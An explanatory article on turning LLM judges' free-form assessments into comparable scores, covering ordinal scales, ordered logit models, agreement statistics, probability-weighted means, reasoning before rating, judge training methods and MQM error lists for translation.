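# Using LLM judges on open-ended and multimodal outputs: how free-form judgements become comparable quantities

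## What a judge produces and what makes two scores comparable

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates another system's output. A developer gives it a task, an answer and usually some grading instructions, and the model writes back an assessment, a score, or both. Some judges also take images, video or sound. Human grading is slow and expensive, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, and researchers turned to judges as the volume of evaluations grew. But judges respond in text, and the people who run evaluations want quantities, such as an average for each system or the share of answers that pass.

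*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock et al., 2025) uses an open question about which part of their aircraft statisticians decided to reinforce during the Second World War. They chose the places where returning planes had no damage, because planes hit there had mostly not returned. Suppose a judge reads two answers to this question. Answer A gives the conclusion and the reason in two sentences. Answer B takes four paragraphs, names the general principle (survivorship bias), applies it to another case and gets a date wrong. The judge writes that A is correct and clear but leaves out the principle, and that B's explanation is excellent but long, with one factual slip. It rates both answers 4 out of 5.

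The two 4s barely help someone choose between A and B, even though the critiques make almost entirely different points. Such ties are common. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges' ratings of single responses cluster in a narrow, high range. When the same judge rated the same response ten times, about one rating in five, and often more, differed from the most frequent score for that response, so either 4 could have been a 5 on another run.

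### Matching words against a reference

Older automatic metrics compare an answer with a reference answer written in advance. Exact match checks whether the two are identical. BLEU counts the short word sequences they share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even with gaps. Suppose the reference is "the areas with the fewest bullet holes". Exact match rejects both the wrong answer "the areas with the most bullet holes" and the right answer "Armour went where returning planes were unscathed", but the wrong answer matches six of the reference's seven words while the right one matches none.

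Whether LLM judges match human scores better than overlap metrics do depends on the task. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, had two people score 450 responses to software tasks and compared their scores with those of judges and overlap metrics. For translating code between programming languages, the best judge method correlated with the human scores at 0.81 and the best overlap metric at 0.34. For generating code, the two were about level. For summarising code in a sentence or two, the overlap metrics correlated better, at 0.47 to the judges' 0.26. Those judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so the last result may be out of date, but newer work points the same way. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found that the overlap metric METEOR correlated with the average human grade at about 0.72, close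 to their judge's 0.76. German exam answers follow a fixed template and cite the same statutes, so good answers share words. Overlap metrics become less reliable the more good answers can differ, and good answers to open questions can differ widely.

### Forms of judgement

A judge can return a critique, a rating, a preference between two outputs (sometimes with a tie allowed) or a list of errors. Most methods Wang and colleagues reviewed use a rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, though one fine-tuned judge, InstructScore, writes error reports. The form of the judgement determines the kind of number it gives. A pass/fail verdict is binary, a rating is one of several ordered levels, and a list of errors gives a count.

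Each form leaves out some information. The rating in the aircraft case omits the reasons. A preference would break the tie between A and B, but *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge that can only choose between two answers cannot report that both are bad. An error list would record one omission for A, and excess length and a wrong date for B, which puts A ahead only if every error counts equally. A critique keeps the most information but is the hardest to compare. Wang and colleagues had their judges' explanations but kept only the final verdict.

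### What changes between two scores

Two scores are comparable when the difference between them reflects a difference between the outputs. How hard this is to ensure depends on what else changed between the two scores.

Scores are easiest to compare when one judge scores two outputs for the same prompt. The judge has to apply its scale consistently, and the scale has to be fine enough to separate the outputs. The two 4s already cast doubt on whether the scale is fine enough.

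Changing the judge makes scores even less comparable. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) imagine a worker who knows paralegal work grading five AI-written summaries of legal cases. On a nine-point scale where 7 or more means acceptable, the worker rates the summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, but the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. The paper's real data look similar. Across 33 judge set-ups rating answers to workplace tasks, the share rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, while workers with experience in the occupation rated 61.1% acceptable. Psychometricians call a rater's general tendency to give low scores "severity".

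Changing only the scale can also change a model's judgements. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested judges on sentiment and toxicity. On a scale from 1 to 7, 12% of judge designs missed the human average by more than 0.2 points, compared with 37% on a scale from −3 to 3, which also has seven levels. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found the best agreement with people on 0–5.

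Researchers often validate a judge by checking whether it ranks several answers to the same prompt correctly. Lyu and Thompson give a short proof that this check cannot validate the level of the scores, which matters when comparing prompts or tasks. Multiplying the scores within each task by a positive number and adding a constant, both chosen separately for each task, preserves every ordering within a task but can shift the task averages to any values. They found over 7,000 cases in which a judge ordered the answers correctly within each of two tasks but got the direction of the difference between the tasks wrong. Rubrics can also differ between tasks. Nagl and colleagues grade long case solutions on ten dimensions and short questions on four, and they warn against comparing single dimensions across the two.

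Comparisons between media are the least understood. Several studies have found that judges avoid the ends of the scale, but *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that this evidence comes almost entirely from text tasks. It is an open question whether a 4 for a photograph means anything like a 4 for an essay.

### Ordinal and interval scales

A rating from 1 to 5 is ordinal, so a 4 is better than a 3, but the numbers don't show how much better. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Averaging ratings assumes equal steps, because a rise from 1 to 2 cancels a fall from 5 to 4.

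Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that the five levels of an ordinal scale could be labelled 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information, since ordinal data record only the order of the levels. Suppose one system earns two ratings of 3, and another earns a 1 and a 4. With the usual labels, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first system leads. The new labels change the averages to 7 and 8.5, which puts the second system ahead. The ranking changes even though the judgements are the same, because averaging relies on an assumption about the distances between levels.

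Statisticians have argued for nearly a century over how much this matters. Some hold that ordinary averages work well enough when each score sums many related items. Syiem and Velloso report much more agreement that a single item should not be analysed this way, and a judge's one overall rating is a single item. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, add that an analyst who treats the levels as plain numbers has no sure way to detect the resulting errors. Katoch and colleagues note that leaderboards still routinely average ratings.

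### The latent score and its cutpoints

The usual remedy is to stop treating the rating as the measurement. Each output gets a latent score, an unobserved position on a continuous quality scale, and the rating is a coarse and noisy report of that position. Cutpoints mark where on the latent scale one rating gives way to the next, so five ratings need four cutpoints. The ordered logit model connects the two:

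P(rating at most k) = sigmoid(cutpoint k − latent score)

Here sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose an output has a latent score of 0.5 and the cutpoints are −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5. The probability of a rating of 1 is sigmoid(−2 − 0.5) = sigmoid(−2.5) ≈ 0.08. The probability of a rating of at most 2 is sigmoid(−0.5 − 0.5) = sigmoid(−1) ≈ 0.27, so the probability of a rating of exactly 2 is about 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.19. The same method gives the probabilities of ratings 3, 4 and 5.

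| Rating | Cutpoint above it | Probability of this rating or lower | Probability of this rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 5 | none | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The model is one way to explain how two different answers can both receive a 4. With these cutpoints, 4 is the most likely rating for an output at 1.1 and for one at 1.8, but their chances of a 5 are 20% and 33%. A single printed rating doesn't show this difference.

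Averaging ratings distorts the distances between latent scores. Raising the latent score from 0.5 to 1.5 lifts the expected rating by 0.59, but raising it from 2.5 to 3.5 lifts the rating by only 0.37, because the scale stops at 5. This happens even though the cutpoints here are equally spaced. If every output has the same amount of noise around its latent score, a better output still gets a higher average. But averages can put systems in the wrong order when one system's quality varies more than another's.

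The analyst estimates the cutpoints from data, and they need not be evenly spaced. Dubois and colleagues fitted the model to simulated ratings from 1 to 10 and found gaps between neighbouring cutpoints ranging from 0.62 to 1.82. A wide gap means that an output has to improve a lot to move up one rating. The rubric may skip a stage of quality at that point, or graders may be reluctant to use that part of the scale, and it is hard to tell which.

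Adding 10 to every latent score and every cutpoint leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the latent scale has no natural zero. A latent score of 0.5 can be interpreted only alongside its cutpoints. Latent scores from two models fitted separately are no more comparable than two raw scores of 4, unless something links their scales.

### Covariates

A covariate is a measured property of an output or prompt that an analyst includes in a statistical model to explain scores. Length in words is the standard example. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, which introduced the Bridge framework, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) write covariates as X = g(prompt, output), where g is a known procedure for turning the pair into numbers. The procedure might count paragraphs, score sentiment or compute an embedding, a list of numbers a model uses to represent text.

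In the ordered logit model, a covariate shifts the latent score. Suppose each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to that score. An answer 200 words longer than another then sits one unit higher, other things equal. With the cutpoints above, a move from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the probability of a 4 or a 5 from 0.38 to 0.62. That would be a large effect, but an analyst cannot tell from the coefficient alone whether longer answers deserved the higher ratings.

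The model can include the grader's identity in the same way. Dubois and colleagues code the judge as +1 and the human as −1, so the gap between them on the latent scale is twice the coefficient.

### Four questions about a judge

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its scores with human scores. The common statistics for this comparison measure different things, as the paralegal example shows. The strict judge is the one that gave 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a new flat judge gives every summary a 7. The worker's ratings were 5 to 9, with 7 as the pass mark.

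| Statistic | Question | Strict judge | Flat judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement on pass/fail | How often do the verdicts match? | 40% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa on pass/fail | How far does agreement exceed chance? | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Is the order the same? | 1 | undefined |
| Mean squared error | How far apart are the ratings? | 16 | 2 |

The strict judge has a perfect rank correlation but a very large squared error. All of that error comes from a constant shift, so adding 4 to each rating would remove it. The flat judge's ratings are much closer on average, but they don't distinguish one summary from another. Llama-3.3-70B came close to this in Lyu and Thompson's audit, where its scores were so uniform that they ordered only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had ranked.

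Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, give an example with 100 items, 10 of which meet a criterion. A judge that always answers "not met" agrees with the humans 90% of the time and has a kappa of 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the same problem in safety evaluation, where raw agreement looks high because judges label most outputs "safe".

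The effect of correcting for chance is easy to overstate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human preferences, and reports that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the difference between these kappas probably comes from ties, since the agreement figure leaves out items that humans called a tie and the reported kappa seems to include them. The choice of benchmark also affects how judges rank. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness.

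Rao and Callison-Burch show that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are equal on yes/no verdicts, so reporting all three adds no evidence beyond reporting one. On 1-to-5 ratings the three differ, and Rao and Callison-Burch prefer a weighted kappa or another statistic that accounts for the order of the levels.

None of these numbers shows why a judge and a human disagree. Dubois and colleagues make this criticism of Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of raters, because a low value can come from random noise or from one grader marking consistently lower. The human labels are uncertain too. Nagl and colleagues' judge missed the average human grade by 10.8 points out of 100, but the highest and lowest of the three blind reviewers' grades for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. Some of that spread is presumably carelessness, but *Validating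 LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* argues that for many items the criteria allow more than one reasonable reading, so a judge that departs from the single recorded label on such an item may not have made a mistake.

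## Reading a rating from the judge's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A printed rating of 4 is therefore one choice from a distribution that may also have given some probability to 3 and 5. An analyst who can see the distribution can turn it into a rating in several ways, which sometimes give different results.

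### Four ways to get a number

Most evaluations ignore the probabilities and parse the text. A program looks for a number in the judge's reply, which may read "4", "4/5" or "a strong 4, perhaps a 5". In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small judges mark answers as correct or incorrect, and their program tried six extraction rules in order of priority. It found a verdict in over 99.8% of replies from the best judges, but in only 94% of the shortest replies from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. If the program fails mostly on replies about difficult answers, dropping those replies changes the average.

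The parsed number also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable token, the number is the mode of the distribution. If it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the number can change from one run to the next.

The third option is the probability-weighted mean. The analyst adds up the probabilities of the tokens that express the same rating, then divides by the total for all ratings so that the results sum to 1. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does this for YES and NO verdicts, and points out that a printed verdict keeps only one bit of the distribution and produces many ties. If a rating such as 85 takes up two tokens, its probability is the probability of 8 times the probability of 5 after 8.

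Suppose the two 4s in the aircraft example came from these distributions:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.85 |
| Answer B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 4 | 3.10 |

For A, the mean is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.85. This is three quarters of a point higher than B's mean, although both have a mode of 4. Like any average of ratings, the mean assumes equal steps between levels, which the ordered logit model avoids. A would still have the higher mean if the levels were labelled with any other increasing numbers, because it is more likely than B to reach at least 2 (95% against 80%), at least 3 (90% against 70%), at least 4 (80% against 60%) and 5 (20% against 0).

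Where an interface hides the probabilities, the analyst can estimate them by running the judge many times and counting the ratings. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) obtained distributions over 1-to-5 answers from several models, using token probabilities where they were available and ten samples at temperature 1 elsewhere. At that temperature, a model draws tokens in exact proportion to its probabilities. Ten samples give a rough estimate. With the distributions above, if each answer is rated once, A scores higher 48% of the time, B scores higher 13.5% of the time, and they tie 38.5% of the time. If ten ratings of each are averaged, B still scores higher about 5% of the time.

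### The mean against the mode

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports the main comparison. The judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each had to identify the better answer in 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, and in 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. The judges rated the answers from 1 to 9 in separate prompts, rated both in one prompt, or chose one without rating them. They used each method with and without writing a short explanation first. A correct choice earned one point and a tie earned half.

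The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases, one for each combination of four judges, three formats, two explanation settings and five sets of pairs, four of them from RewardBench. When the judges rated answers separately without explaining, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. The mode gave both answers the same rating in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's. On those pairs the mean scored 72% and 69% of the available points, while a tie scores 50%. Breaking ties therefore added 0.17 × (72 − 50) ≈ 3.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 0.35 × (69 − 50) ≈ 6.7 for Llama, out of total gains of 4.0 and 7.1. When the mode rated the two answers differently, it was about as accurate as the mean. So the mean should help most with a judge that often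 gives equal ratings.

Taking the mode still produces many ties on a finer scale. When Wang, Zhang and Choi moved from 9 levels to 99, the mode's tie rate rose to 20% for GPT-4o and fell only to 24% for Llama. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole rating at 99 levels produced ties in only 3% of pairs for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama.

They also tried a comparison that doesn't assume equal steps. It is the chance that a random rating of one answer is higher than a random rating of the other, minus the chance that it is lower. For A and B above, that is 0.48 − 0.135 = 0.345 in A's favour. Its accuracy was 87.8% for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama, almost the same as the mean's, so assuming equal steps seems to have made little difference on this test. A version of the mean that penalised answers for their chance of a low rating did slightly better, at 88.4% and 79.9%.

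### Reasoning before the rating

Developers often ask a judge to explain itself first, hoping for a more considered rating. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this narrows the judge's probability distribution over ratings. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate RewardBench ratings fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 with one, and Llama's fell from 0.101 to 0.060. After an explanation, the mean is usually close to the mode, so there is less to gain from reading the probabilities.

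Skipping the explanation gave better results in 30 of the 40 cases where judges rated answers and the mean was used as the score. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found something similar with a 32-billion-parameter judge and a scale from 0 to 2. The judge's scores agreed better with human annotations when they came before the explanation, and omitting the explanation cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10. But small judges that had to choose between two answers often needed the explanation. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

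The distribution narrows because the judge has already committed itself. By the time it reaches the rating, its own explanation is part of the text it is continuing, so the probabilities are conditional on that explanation. The full distribution averages over all the explanations the judge might have written:

P(rating | answer) = Σ P(reasoning | answer) × P(rating | answer, reasoning)

The sum runs over every possible line of reasoning. Reading the probabilities after one explanation gives the last factor for a single term.

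Suppose a judge that reasons before rating fails to detect the wrong date in answer B in 60% of runs. In those runs it assigns probability 0.9 to a 5 and 0.1 to a 4, for a mean of 4.9. In the other 40% it detects the error and assigns 0.9 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 4, for a mean of 3.1. The mean over all runs is 0.6 × 4.9 + 0.4 × 3.1 = 4.18. Each run looks confident, with a variance of only 0.09, but the variance over all runs is 0.87, so the probabilities from one run reflect only about a tenth of the total variance.

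Sampling corrects this if the judge writes new reasoning each time. Drawing many ratings after the same explanation would only reproduce the narrow distribution. The analyst can average the printed ratings or, where probabilities are available, the means from each run. In this example, averaging the means removes only the 0.09, so it is barely more precise, and most of the precision has to come from more runs.

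Wang, Zhang and Choi read each rating after one explanation, in which the judge chose the most probable token at every step. They say they did not try combining many reasoning runs. Their result is evidence against trusting the probabilities after one explanation, but it doesn't show whether averaging over many explanations would beat a judge that doesn't explain.

### Reasoning models and hidden probabilities

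Those four judges date from 2024 or earlier. Many newer models are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) warns that, for such models, probabilities computed from the prompt alone may not match the answers the models give after reasoning. In some models the reasoning can't be turned off, and Laddha and colleagues could not get a quick verdict from these because the reasoning used up the 10-token limit before any verdict appeared.

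Their results also make it harder to say that reasoning hurts a judge. Phi-4-Reasoning shares a base model with Phi-4 but always reasons. On MT-Bench conversations, Phi-4's 1-to-5 scores had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the reference scores, compared with 0.57 for Phi-4-Reasoning. On summaries, Phi-4 did better, at 0.52 compared with 0.48. The reference scores for the summaries came from human annotators, but those for the 80 conversations came from two much larger language models, so the large gain is in agreement with other models and may not carry over to people.

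Access to probabilities has meanwhile shrunk. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked what the main commercial interfaces return:

| Model | Release | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | August 2024, April 2025 | top 20 tokens |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | none |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | December 2025, March 2026 | top 5 tokens, in some configurations |
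| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | top 20 tokens |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 3.1 Pro | November 2025, February 2026 | none |
| All Claude models | – | none |

Five tokens are just enough for a scale from 1 to 5, if all five are ratings on that scale, but far too few for a scale from 1 to 100.

One substitute for the judge's probabilities is to ask it how sure it is. Researchers used to advise against this because models overstated their confidence and favoured round numbers. Hsiao asked for a true/false verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100, warned the judge that it had been overconfident before, and had it argue both sides first. On nine fact-checking tasks, adding the warning and the two-sided argument brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy for all ten leading models tested. For GPT-5.4, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 12.7 to 9.1 percentage points. With these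 additions, older models lost 1.8 points of accuracy on average, while newer ones gained 0.7.

Hsiao then compared stated confidence with G-Eval, a 2023 method that averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it. Across four GPT models, stated confidence followed human ratings of summaries more closely with each generation, while G-Eval's agreement with them rose and fell. The result covers only one company's models, and the two methods differ in their prompts as well as in how they derive a score, so it doesn't show that the probabilities have become less informative.

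*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) supports the same conclusion for pairwise judging. It used 490 pairs of answers to compare two ways of estimating the chance that answer A is better. The probabilities that the judge stated in words differed from the true rate by 0.12 on average, and the token probabilities differed by 0.27. In one group of pairs, the token probabilities gave A an average 3% chance of being better, but A was better in 31% of them.

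The mean's advantage does seem to hold for newer open models. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested six small judges, some of them recent, and in most valid runs the mean correlated better with human ratings than the most probable rating did. None of these studies repeats the 120-case comparison on leading commercial reasoning models. For those models, the closest equivalent of the mean is an average over repeated written ratings, and each repeat adds to the cost.

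### Number of levels and wording

Both the mean and the mode depend on the scale in the prompt. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* allowed fractional scores on all three scales, so the advantage of the 0–5 scale reported earlier can't come from having fewer levels. The study converted all scores to a common range and measured how well each judge agreed with itself across scales, with 1 meaning identical scores. Agreement averaged 0.96 on moral choices but 0.74 on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench. Judges generally agreed best with people on the 0–5 scale, but on MT-Bench they did so on the 0–10 scale.

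Liu and colleagues found even less consistency. They tried ranges ending at 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100 in 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each range performed best in at least one combination. Using a labelled validation sample to choose the scale and how to read it worked better on new data than always using 1–5 or 1–10. This seems better than any fixed number of levels, though it needs human labels.

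Wording matters as well as range. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) studied a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each rating and writes no text. They tested three of these models, Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, on 1,500 texts each for humour, helpfulness and summary relevance. The usual rubric had four or five levels, each with a verbal description. The variants had three levels, seven levels, or the usual descriptions in reverse order.

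To compare formats, the levels were numbered from 0 and each score was divided by the highest level, so a 3 on a scale from 0 to 6 became 0.5. For the reversed rubric, the result was subtracted from 1. Using seven levels lowered Jev's humour scores by 7.6 points out of 100, and using three raised its relevance scores by 5.9. Repeating an identical request moved scores by less than 1.5 points on average, so random variation doesn't explain these shifts. Reversing the descriptions also moved the scores.

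The order of the texts changed much less. Jev's scores under the new formats had rank correlations of 0.963 to 0.996 with its usual scores. Clef Flash was less stable on relevance, at 0.903 to 0.938. Even if the order stayed the same, a drop of 7.6 would make a text scored at 63 fail a pass mark of 60. The variants changed both the descriptions and the number of levels, so the study can't show which caused the shifts.

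Getting probabilities directly also doesn't guarantee that they match human opinion. Under the usual rubric, these models' scores had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.58 with average human ratings.

### Finer scores and pooled distributions

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) combine a finer scale with the mean. They ask the judge for a rating out of 100, turn its scores for the 100 possible ratings into probabilities with a softmax (which exponentiates each score and divides by the total), then take the mean rating and shrink it to the original five-point scale. The softmax has to act on log-probabilities or the model's raw scores, because applying it to ordinary probabilities would flatten them, and a judge certain of 100 would come out at about 51. The published formula also shrinks the score without adding a constant, so a scale from 1 to 100 ends up between 0.04 and 4.04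 instead of the expected 1 to 5. This doesn't change the order of the answers, but it would affect which ones reach a pass mark.

The method aims to reduce conflicts between ratings and direct comparisons, such as when a judge rates one answer higher but prefers the other. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of conflicting pairs fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. Part of that fall is nearly automatic, because two equal ratings count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison picks a winner, and fine-grained averages tie less often. TrustJudge also changes how the judge compares pairs, which may account for some of the rest.

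Wang, Song and colleagues prove that different distributions can have the same discrete score but different means, as A and B do. The mean loses information too, since a judge that always gives 3 and one that gives 1 or 5 equally often both average 3, although the second is far less certain.

JudgeMoE tries to use that extra information by pooling the distributions of several judges before it computes a score. For each answer, a small trained model assigns each judge a weight based on all the judges' distributions. JudgeMoE then takes a weighted geometric mean of the judges' probabilities for each rating, raises the results to the power 1/0.7 to sharpen the distribution, rescales them to sum to 1 and computes the mean rating.

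Suppose two equally weighted judges rate the same answer, one with A's distribution and the other with B's. Averaging their means gives 3.48. JudgeMoE pools the distributions by multiplying probabilities, which gives a mean of 3.66. The pooled distribution puts a probability of 0.83 on a rating of 4, which both judges favoured, and almost nothing on 5, because the second judge gave it no chance. Multiplying favours ratings that the judges agree on, but one badly mistaken judge can rule out the right rating, a weakness Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

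On ten combinations of dataset and scale, JudgeMoE's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.383 with human ratings. Pooling the same six judges with equal weights gave 0.304, and the best single judge for each combination gave 0.341. JudgeMoE's lead over the best single judge could be chance, since the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. When six more combinations were included, JudgeMoE beat the best single judge by 0.039 on average and did better in 12 of the 16. This comparison is demanding because nobody knows in advance which judge will be best. Still, the gain is modest for a method that needs six judges, their probabilities and human ratings to train on.

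### Training a judge to produce numbers

All these methods take the judge's probabilities as given. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping its probability close to the correct rating, because it treats each rating as an unrelated token. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct token. If the correct rating is 1, a judge that puts 0.5 on 1 and 0.5 on 2 has a penalty of 0.69, and so does a judge that puts 0.5 on 1 and 0.5 on 5.

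Regression-aware training penalises the squared distance between the mean and the correct rating. If the correct rating is 1, the first judge's mean of 1.5 gives a penalty of 0.25, and the second judge's mean of 3 gives a penalty of 4. The mean suits this penalty because, under the judge's distribution, it minimises the expected squared error, whereas the mode is the rating most likely to be exactly right.

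*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) extended this training to judges that reason before they rate. Its penalty adds the squared error of the mean rating, computed after a single chain of reasoning, to the usual cross-entropy on the text. A model first learns from reasoning that GPT-4 wrote. That model then writes its own reasoning for the training examples, and a fresh copy of the starting model learns from this reasoning paired with the original correct ratings.

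The second stage fixes a mismatch between training and use. On the training examples, the first-stage model had a typical error of 0.12 rating points when it was given GPT-4's reasoning, but 0.63 when it used its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 whether the model used the reasoning in its training data or its own. Without that stage, the average correlation with the reference ratings on four test sets was 0.556, about the same as the 0.557 from standard training.

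With both stages, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge reached 0.650. A model trained with cross-entropy on self-written reasoning scored 0.521 when the researchers used its written rating and 0.617 when they took the mean, so taking the mean added almost 0.1. Squared-error training added the remaining 0.033. But taking the mean from the untrained Mistral model, without any reasoning, gave only 0.247, so the mean isn't enough when a judge's probabilities carry little information about quality.

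Chiang and colleagues also averaged ratings over several lines of reasoning. This improved the judges with standard training but hardly changed TRACT's results, so a TRACT judge needs only one line of reasoning per rating and takes little compute to run. To train one, however, a developer needs a model with open weights and a large set of rated examples. GPT-4 rated the roughly 100,000 training examples used here, so the judge learned to reproduce GPT-4's scale, including any severity or bias.

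## Adding up listed errors and rubric criteria

The methods so far start from one rating of a whole answer. An analyst can instead ask the judge many small questions, such as whether a phrase is wrong or whether the answer mentions a certain fact, and add up the results. Translation researchers do this with lists of errors, and many newer benchmarks use rubrics of yes-or-no criteria.

### Error lists for translations

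Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a standard scheme for scoring translations. The annotator, human or machine, marks each span of text that contains an error and gives it a type (such as mistranslation or grammar) and a severity. A formula then turns the list into a penalty. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, use the common weights of 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error. Critical errors, such as output that isn't a translation at all, generally cost 25, according to Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*

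Suppose a German sentence means "The bridge has been closed since 1994 because engineers found cracks in its foundations". A system translates it as "The bridge has been open since 1994, because engineers found out cracks in its foundations".

| Span | Type | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "open" | mistranslation | major | 5 |
| "found out" | grammar | minor | 1 |
| comma after "1994" | punctuation | minor | 0.1 |
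| Total | | | 6.1 |

The penalty depends heavily on the severity labels. If the judge had labelled "open" as a minor error, the penalty would have been 2.1. The weights also determine how much each kind of error counts relative to the others. A translation with the right meaning but seven awkward phrases would have a penalty of 7 and rank below this one, which reverses the meaning. Penalties grow with the length of a text, so comparing texts of different lengths requires dividing each penalty by the text's length.

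A simpler scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), keeps the spans and severities, but the annotator gives the overall score from 0 to 100 directly.

### How well judges find errors

Researchers usually measure agreement on spans with F1. If a judge marks four spans and a human marks five, and three match, the judge's precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.67.

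Almaghout, Federmann and Gao compared four models with professional annotators on data from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. They also quote results from WMT's 2025 competition for automatic metrics. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had three experts annotate each of 600 English–Russian translations and compared judges with the experts. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, used benchmark questions machine-translated into nine languages.

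| Data | What counts as a match | F1 of judges | F1 of another human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almaghout and colleagues, WMT 2023 | any overlap | 0.39–0.44 | 0.51 |
| WMT 2025 competition | each character counted separately | 0.09–0.13 | 0.47 |
| Popov and colleagues | any overlap, each span used once | 0.49 (GPT-5.4), 0.52 (three models combined) | 0.46 |
| Thellmann and colleagues | overlap of at least 80% of the shorter span | 0.55 (GPT-5.2), 0.13–0.23 (three other models) | not measured |

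The matching rules and texts differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The two best results come from newer models, but the prompt also affects the score. With the same GPT-5.4, a widely used earlier prompt reached only 0.31 on Popov and colleagues' data. Their prompt included two worked examples whose annotations several experts had agreed on. They developed it on the same translations, which may inflate their result, but the three-model version also beat a second human annotator on two other language pairs with MQM data. On three pairs with ESA data, it beat the second annotator on one and scored lower on the other two.

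Human experts agree with each other only moderately, so matching them is a modest standard. Minor errors are the hardest to agree on. In Almaghout and colleagues' WMT 2023 data, humans agreed on minor errors with an F1 of 0.33, while the judges' F1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.17. This low agreement matters more as translation improves, because the best systems increasingly differ only in minor errors.

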